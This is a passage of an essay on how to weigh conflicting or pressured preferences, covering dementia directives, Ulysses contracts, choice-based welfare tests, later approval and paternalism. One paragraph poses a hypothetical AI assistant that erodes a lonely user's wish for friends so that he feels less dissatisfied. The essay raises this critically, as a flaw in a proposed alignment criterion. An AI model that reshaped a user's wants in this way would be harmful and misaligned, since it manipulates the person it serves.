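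Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in 1995 that healthy people often know little about living with dementia, and that Margo cannot revise her document now that she has it. Many people also care less than Dworkin supposes about giving their lives an overall shape, and take each day as it comes. Dresser also questioned whether someone who has lost most of her memories and aims is still, in the sense that matters, the person who signed. In any case, the patient is enjoying her life, and Dresser thinks the state may protect her.

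The doubt about identity is the weakest of these objections. If Margo were a new person, her savings would belong to somebody who no longer exists, and few people would accept that. Margo's lack of information is a more serious objection, because people are bad at predicting how they will feel in unfamiliar states. It would matter less if she had nursed her own mother through dementia before she signed.

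Dresser and Dworkin could agree that Margo's advance directive is excellent evidence of what she valued when she wrote it. They disagree about how much weight those values should have now that she no longer holds them, so more evidence about the younger Margo would not resolve their disagreement.

Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) questioned an assumption behind the debate, that a person who cannot remember her life or see it as a whole has only experiential interests left. On her account, someone who values a thing thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, or judges herself by how well she lives up to it. A person can do either without remembering what happened yesterday. Jaworska cites Dr B, a retired scientist with Alzheimer's who was helping a psychologist with research. He was proud of contributing to a scientific project and dismissed the games at his day centre as filler.

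Dr B would probably have needed reminding when the next session was. Jaworska thinks this doesn't matter much, because as long as he supplies the values, other people can work out how to put them into practice. If she is right, some people who fail the legal test for capacity can still hold values that may conflict with an old directive, and their carers can't dismiss what they say as a passing urge. Raibley's stricter account of valuing also requires the attitude to last and the person to be adequately informed, which would exclude some of the people Jaworska has in mind.

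Firlik's description doesn't show whether Margo valued her painting or only enjoyed it. Her carers could get some evidence by offering her another activity that she enjoyed as much. If she was just as happy with that, painting was probably one pleasure among others. If she protested that she had work to finish, she might be more like Dr B. The vegetarian's carers could simply tell her that the sausages are meat. If she then pushes the plate away, she still values being vegetarian and had only lost track of what she was eating.

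### Instructions for the next episode

Margo had never had dementia when she signed her advance directive. By contrast, someone with bipolar disorder may have been through several episodes of mania, recovered each time, and know what the next will be like. Such a person can write a self-binding directive, which asks others to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens without steering towards them.

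Suppose a woman has twice run up large debts while manic. She writes a directive saying that if she sleeps less than three hours a night for four nights and starts giving money away, her sister should call the clinic, and the doctors should admit her and give her the medicine that worked last time. She adds that by then she will insist she has never felt better. Her directive partly answers both Dresser and Whiting. She is writing from experience and can revise the document after each episode. Since she has said which wishes she disowns, nobody else has to decide that her values are pathological.

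In a survey of 565 people in the UK with bipolar disorder, 82 per cent endorsed self-binding directives (Gergel et al., 2021). Most of the supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. However, approving of a directive is easier than living under one, and people who chose to answer the survey may have been more interested in such directives than others.

The timing is a serious difficulty because the woman wants help on the fourth night, before the money has gone, when she may still be able to understand and weigh what the doctors tell her. Normally, a refusal made with capacity overrides anything the person wrote earlier. If the doctors wait until she clearly lacks capacity, they may be too late to prevent the harm that led her to write the directive, but if they act sooner, they override the refusal of someone who meets the usual standard for capacity.

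Legal systems differ in how far they let people commit in advance to treatment they may later refuse. Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008. In England and Wales, people can make a binding advance refusal of treatment under the Mental Capacity Act, but they cannot use it to demand treatment, and doctors can sometimes override it if they detain the person under mental health law. The Mental Health Act 2025 provides for advance choice documents, in which people record their wishes for a future crisis. Clinicians will have to take those wishes into account, but the document does not bind people to accept treatment if they refuse it at the time.

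Directives also depend on the people who apply them. The woman might sleep badly because she has a new baby, and give money away because a friend needs it. A relative who disapproves of the gift could cite the directive. She might also have changed her mind about the medicine since she signed, for reasons unrelated to mania. Requiring yearly renewal, and a second opinion before anyone acts on the directive, would reduce these risks but not remove them.

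It is not always obvious which of a person's states is the healthy one. A songwriter may do her best work when she is slightly manic and feel dull on her medication. During a month when she is low and worried about her debts, she might sign a directive that would end any future manic period within days. When her mood next lifts, she could fairly object that she signed it when she was too low to remember why she valued those periods.

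## Tests for deciding which preferences to count

The songwriter wants one thing when she is low and another when her mood lifts, and her doctors need a way to choose between them. They could count only what she wants on every occasion, wait to see which decision she later approves of, or treat her low mood and ask her again. These tests don't require anyone to imagine what she would want if she were fully informed, but each can give the wrong answer or no answer.

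### Agreement across occasions

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to judge what is better for someone whose choices conflict. They wanted to rely on her choices alone, without guessing at her hidden aims. They describe each occasion by the set of options, X, and an "ancillary condition", d. This is a feature of the occasion that may affect what she picks but that has no bearing on her welfare, such as the order of the options on a page. C(X, d) is whatever she is willing to choose on that occasion, and G is the set of occasions that count, which they call the welfare-relevant domain. She unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P* y, under this condition:

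x P* y if and only if, for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y, y is not in C(X, d)

In other words, she never chooses y when she could have x.

Suppose a researcher asks a woman three times whether she would let the police track her phone for a year if a stranger were threatening to kill her. She says no in April, yes in July, when a stranger really is threatening her, and no again in October, after his arrest. The question describes the same danger each time, so her options have not changed.

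| Occasions that count | Does she ever choose A? | Does she ever choose B? | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, July and October | Yes | Yes | None |
| April and October | Yes | No | A above B |
| July alone | No | Yes | B above A |

If all three answers count, the test doesn't rank A and B. Dropping the July answer puts A first, but someone who thinks that only people in danger understand danger could count the July answer alone, which puts B first. The definition is the same in every row, so the ranking depends entirely on which answers are excluded.

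Bernheim and Rangel accept that a pattern of choices can't settle which of those choices should count. One merit of the relation they use to rank options is that it never ranks what a person chose, on an occasion that counts, below something else available at the time. They prove that no other relation with this property ranks more pairs of options. Another merit is that it can't rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

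Following the majority would break the tie, but the result depends on when the researcher asked. The majority favours refusing by two answers to one, but would have favoured agreeing if the researcher had asked every day in July. Bernheim and Rangel add that a rare occasion may be the best time to judge, since people may understand a need better when it is immediate. This is close to the symmetry objection, that comfort can mislead people as fear does.

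Asking the woman which answer she wants to count doesn't help much. She has to reply in some state of mind, so someone could question that reply too, along with any later reply about whether to trust it. If she tells the police in April to ignore anything she says in a panic, they may have her permission, but she could still have been wrong about what she would need.

Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if the person had misunderstood her options. They mention American visitors to Britain who look left, step off the kerb and get hit by a car coming from the right. Nobody infers that these visitors wanted to be hit. A simple test of what someone knows can reveal a misunderstanding. If the woman agreed in July because she thought an officer would reach her within a minute, although the police had told her it would take twenty, we have a reason to drop that answer. We don't have this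 reason if she understood the offer and was just more afraid.

Fear can be part of an option or only part of the circumstances in which someone chooses. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as relevant to welfare, so a full description of a snack includes how hungry the person will be when she eats it. To decide whether a condition belongs to the option, they suggest asking whether it would stay the same if somebody else made the choice for her. For the Amsterdam office workers who chose snacks a week ahead, hunger on the day of delivery passes this test, but hunger while choosing does not. Similarly, the fear the woman would feel over the coming year is part of what she is choosing, whereas a fright that lasts only as long as the interview is not. The distinction is hard to apply to the women who changed their minds about anaesthesia during labour, because they were choosing while in the pain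 that anaesthesia would relieve.

### Whether there is a preference beneath the errors

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) use "preference purification" to mean excluding a person's mistaken choices in the hope that the remaining ones will show what that person really wants. They doubt that there is always a consistent preference to find, and they think the approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

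In one thought experiment, a cafeteria customer named Joe takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but with Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory and perfect self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. These facts may not settle which snack is better for him overall. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. So even with all his errors corrected, Joe's choices might still depend on the layout of the counter.

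A defender of purification could insist that a truly rational person ranks every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to make up a ranking of cake and fruit, and it is hard to see why we should call that ranking Joe's.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If a customer picks the more expensive of two suppliers of the same electricity because the tariffs confused her, we can safely assume she wanted to pay less. We have no comparable basis for judging whether Joe wanted cake.

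In reply, *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* says that we can correct people's mistakes without supposing that a rational agent is hidden inside them. It uses Bernheim's later definition, under which a person made a mistake if she chose based on a view of her options that conflicted with information she had, and would have chosen differently without that error. *The econ within or the econ above* also defends purification without an inner agent, by appealing to structural rationality.

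Bernheim's definition avoids the objection but corrects fewer choices. It would correct the electricity customer's choice but not Joe's. A frightened person who misjudges the odds is like the electricity customer. If she judges the odds correctly but cares more about safety while she is afraid, she may be more like Joe, and there may be no error to correct.

Conflicting choices can still reveal some of a person's preferences. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students choosing between a coffee mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12, while students who owned the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. If one person gave both figures, we couldn't say which was correct, but we could say that she prefers the mug to $2 and $10 to the mug.

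### Later approval

A doctor who admits an unwilling patient to hospital may hope that she will later agree with the decision. Angela Guarda and her colleagues studied this in 2007 among 139 patients hospitalized for eating disorders. About a third said on arrival that they did not need to be there. Two weeks later, roughly four in ten of that group had changed their minds.

Regular meals may have helped them think more clearly, in which case their later view deserves more trust. But they were still on the ward, and a patient who wants to go home has a reason to agree with the staff. More than half of the reluctant patients had not changed their minds, so a doctor who expects a given reluctant patient to thank her later will probably be wrong.

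Later regret can be just as hard to interpret. In 2002 Madhav Goyal and his colleagues published interviews with 305 people in Chennai, India, who had sold a kidney, on average six years earlier. Nearly all had sold to pay off debts, and the average payment was about $1,070. About three-quarters were still in debt when interviewed, and their average family income had fallen by about a third. Most said their health had worsened, and 79 per cent would not recommend selling a kidney.

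The sellers did not necessarily act against their own values. They wanted to get out of debt and mostly didn't, so they may regret only that the sale didn't clear their debts. They may also advise others not to sell without regretting their own decision. A man might warn his neighbours against it and still think that he had no better choice when the moneylender was demanding payment. To find out, an interviewer would have to ask whether he would sell again in the same position, knowing only what he knew then.

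Approval after the event can also come from getting used to it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research showing that people often come to value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if their initial preference was weak. Patients might similarly come to accept a decision that a doctor made for them. If most patients later approve of being admitted whether or not they needed it, an objection is much stronger evidence than approval. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 90 per cent of patients who needed admission approve of it later, and so do 70 per cent of those who didn't need it. A doctor who was 50 per cent sure that a patient needed admission should be 56 per cent sure if the patient later approves, but only 25 per cent sure if she still objects.

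An intervention can even produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. Kanwal and Tran's proposal shows how this could happen with AI systems that change what their users want. One of their conditions for allowing a system to follow a policy is

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl

Here τ is everything that happens to the person over some period, and θ_T is her preferences at the end. D_refl measures how dissatisfied she is with what happened, judged by those final preferences, and ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

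Suppose a lonely man asks an AI assistant for help. The assistant could encourage him to move closer to his friends. He would see them often, but he would have to give up a job he liked, and his dissatisfaction would be 20. Or the assistant could talk to him every evening until he no longer wanted friends, and his dissatisfaction would be 5. If the limit on dissatisfaction is 10, this condition rules out the move and allows the evening conversations. The assistant can satisfy the condition by improving the man's life or by changing what he minds.

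One of Kanwal and Tran's four other requirements limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. They compare her preferences with those she would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. This limit would probably forbid the evening conversations, but in medicine it might also forbid a successful treatment for anorexia, which greatly changes what a patient wants. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Somebody then needs an independent view of which changes are improvements, as with Nussbaum's educational videos.

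Later approval is more convincing if the person still approves after learning how that approval came about. The lonely man might be content until he learns that the assistant had set out to stop him missing his friends. It also helps to ask people who had the opposite experience. If patients who avoided admission are just as glad as those who were admitted, either group's approval is poor evidence about who was right.

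### Relieving the pressure and asking again

Sometimes the pressure can be reduced before anyone acts, as when a doctor treats a patient's pain before they discuss surgery, or a court postpones an eviction. The person can then answer for herself in better conditions, though her answer may well stay the same. In the American study, most of the older patients who recovered from depression wanted no more life-sustaining treatment than before, so low mood alone did not explain their earlier answers.

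The main difficulty is that relief usually changes a person's options as well as their state of mind. A man who would sell a kidney to clear a debt will probably refuse once somebody has paid it. His refusal doesn't mean he was thinking badly before, so an interviewer should also ask what he would want if he were in debt again. If he says he still wouldn't sell, the debt may have affected his judgment. But people who feel safe tend to underestimate how fear would affect them, so he could also be wrong.

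Some decisions can't wait, such as when a patient needs an operation tonight. Brief relief also shows little when a pressure has lasted too long. After a month of security, we still won't know what the second tenant, whom clerks kept off the electoral register, would have cared about if she had been free to vote since she was eighteen.

An official can also misuse this test by repeating the question only when he dislikes the answer. Suppose 100 tenants are asked whether they would trade their votes for a home, 50 say yes, and a fifth of people switch for no particular reason when asked again. If the official goes back only to the 50 who said yes, 10 of them switch, and 60 tenants now say they would keep their votes. If he goes back to everyone, 10 switch in each direction and the split stays at 50 to 50. He should decide whom to ask again before he hears anyone's first answer.

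### Discounting a wish and overruling the person

Discounting a wish means treating it as weak evidence of what someone values, which is different from overruling the person by acting against it. A surgeon may think that a patient is refusing an operation out of temporary fear, but capacity law can still require the surgeon to respect the refusal.

Paternalism means interfering with someone against her will for her own good, so overruling someone is not always paternalistic. A state that refuses to buy votes, for example, may be protecting other citizens. Infante and colleagues point out that paternalism looks milder when officials describe the choices they discourage as mistakes. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate knows she is going against what the child wants, but an official who thinks a tenant's wish is a mistake can tell himself he is giving her what she really wants, even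 while she objects.

How sure an official should be before overruling someone depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that she would endorse her wish on informed reflection. H is the harm of blocking a wish that she would endorse, and L is the harm of granting one that she wouldn't. R is the harm that overruling her does in either case, including the insult and her loss of control over her own life. Granting the wish has the lower expected cost when

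pH + R > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > (L − R)/(H + L)

The table shows how high p must be for two wishes, again with made-up numbers. In both, H is 30.

| Wish | If overruling does no harm in itself (R = 0) | If it does (R = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to undo (L = 90) | Above 75% | Above 58% |
| Easy to undo (L = 30) | Above 50% | Above 17% |

If p is 40 per cent and R is 20, the official should block the wish that is hard to undo and grant the one that is easy to undo, even though he is equally doubtful about both. Someone who thinks overruling a capable adult is always worse than letting her make a bad choice would set R above L, and so would never overrule her for her own good.

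Officials are likely to misjudge these harms, because the harm of granting a bad wish is easier to see than the harm of refusing a good one. Researchers can interview people who sold a kidney, but it is harder to find a man who wanted to sell, couldn't, and lost his house. Officials may also underestimate R, since they don't lose control of a decision themselves. And if tenants learn that saying they are frightened leads to interference, some will stop saying it.

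There are also ways to influence someone without overruling her. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010, as Infante and colleagues report, that rational persuasion leaves a person in control of her decision, whereas exploiting flaws in how people decide reduces that control. A housing adviser who explains the court's figures to a tenant uses rational persuasion. An official who ticks his preferred option on the form in advance is relying on the tenant not to notice, even though she can change it.

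If nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as in advanced dementia, Bernheim and Rangel see a role for paternalism and suggest using the choices of similar people who can think clearly. For a person who has paralysing anxiety attacks, they would try to predict what a clear-headed person with the same anxiety would choose, rather than use the choices of someone who never feels anxious.

### Applying the tests to the tenant

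Nobody can offer the first tenant a choice between a home and voting, so the test of agreement has to rely on what she says she would choose. Her voting record doesn't help directly, because she never had to give up a home to vote.

With the earlier figures, she keeps her vote when calm if her chance of staying housed is above 70 per cent, but when frightened she keeps it only if that chance is above 90 per cent.

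| Chance of keeping her home without the bargain | Calm choice | Frightened choice | Ranking if both count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | The bargain | The bargain | The bargain first |
| 80% | Her vote | The bargain | None |
| 95% | Her vote | Her vote | Her vote first |

Her real chance is 80 per cent. If that figure was available to her but she thought her chance was 40 per cent, the officer can exclude the answer she gave because she had misunderstood her options. But if she knows the right figure and still wants the bargain out of fear, Bernheim and Rangel's test leaves the two options unranked. If the real chance were 60 per cent, the officer would not need to decide whether her frightened answer counts.

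Suppose she keeps her vote and is still in her flat in June. If she says she is glad, that is fairly weak evidence, since she might also have grown content with a home and no vote. If she says she should still have been free to take the bargain, the officer should give that more weight, because she would be disagreeing with a result that most people would find easy to accept.

The officer might not have to wait until June. If the court postpones the case for three months, he can ask her again once she has slept and spoken to the adviser. He should ask what she would want if the notice came back, and ask the same questions of tenants who said they would keep their votes.

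If the court won't wait, the nearest real choice may be the hostel place in another town, though taking it would mean she couldn't vote in the May election. The officer may doubt that leaving reflects what she values. He should still let her go, because she can register again before the next election, and if he is wrong to stop her, she could spend the spring on the street.
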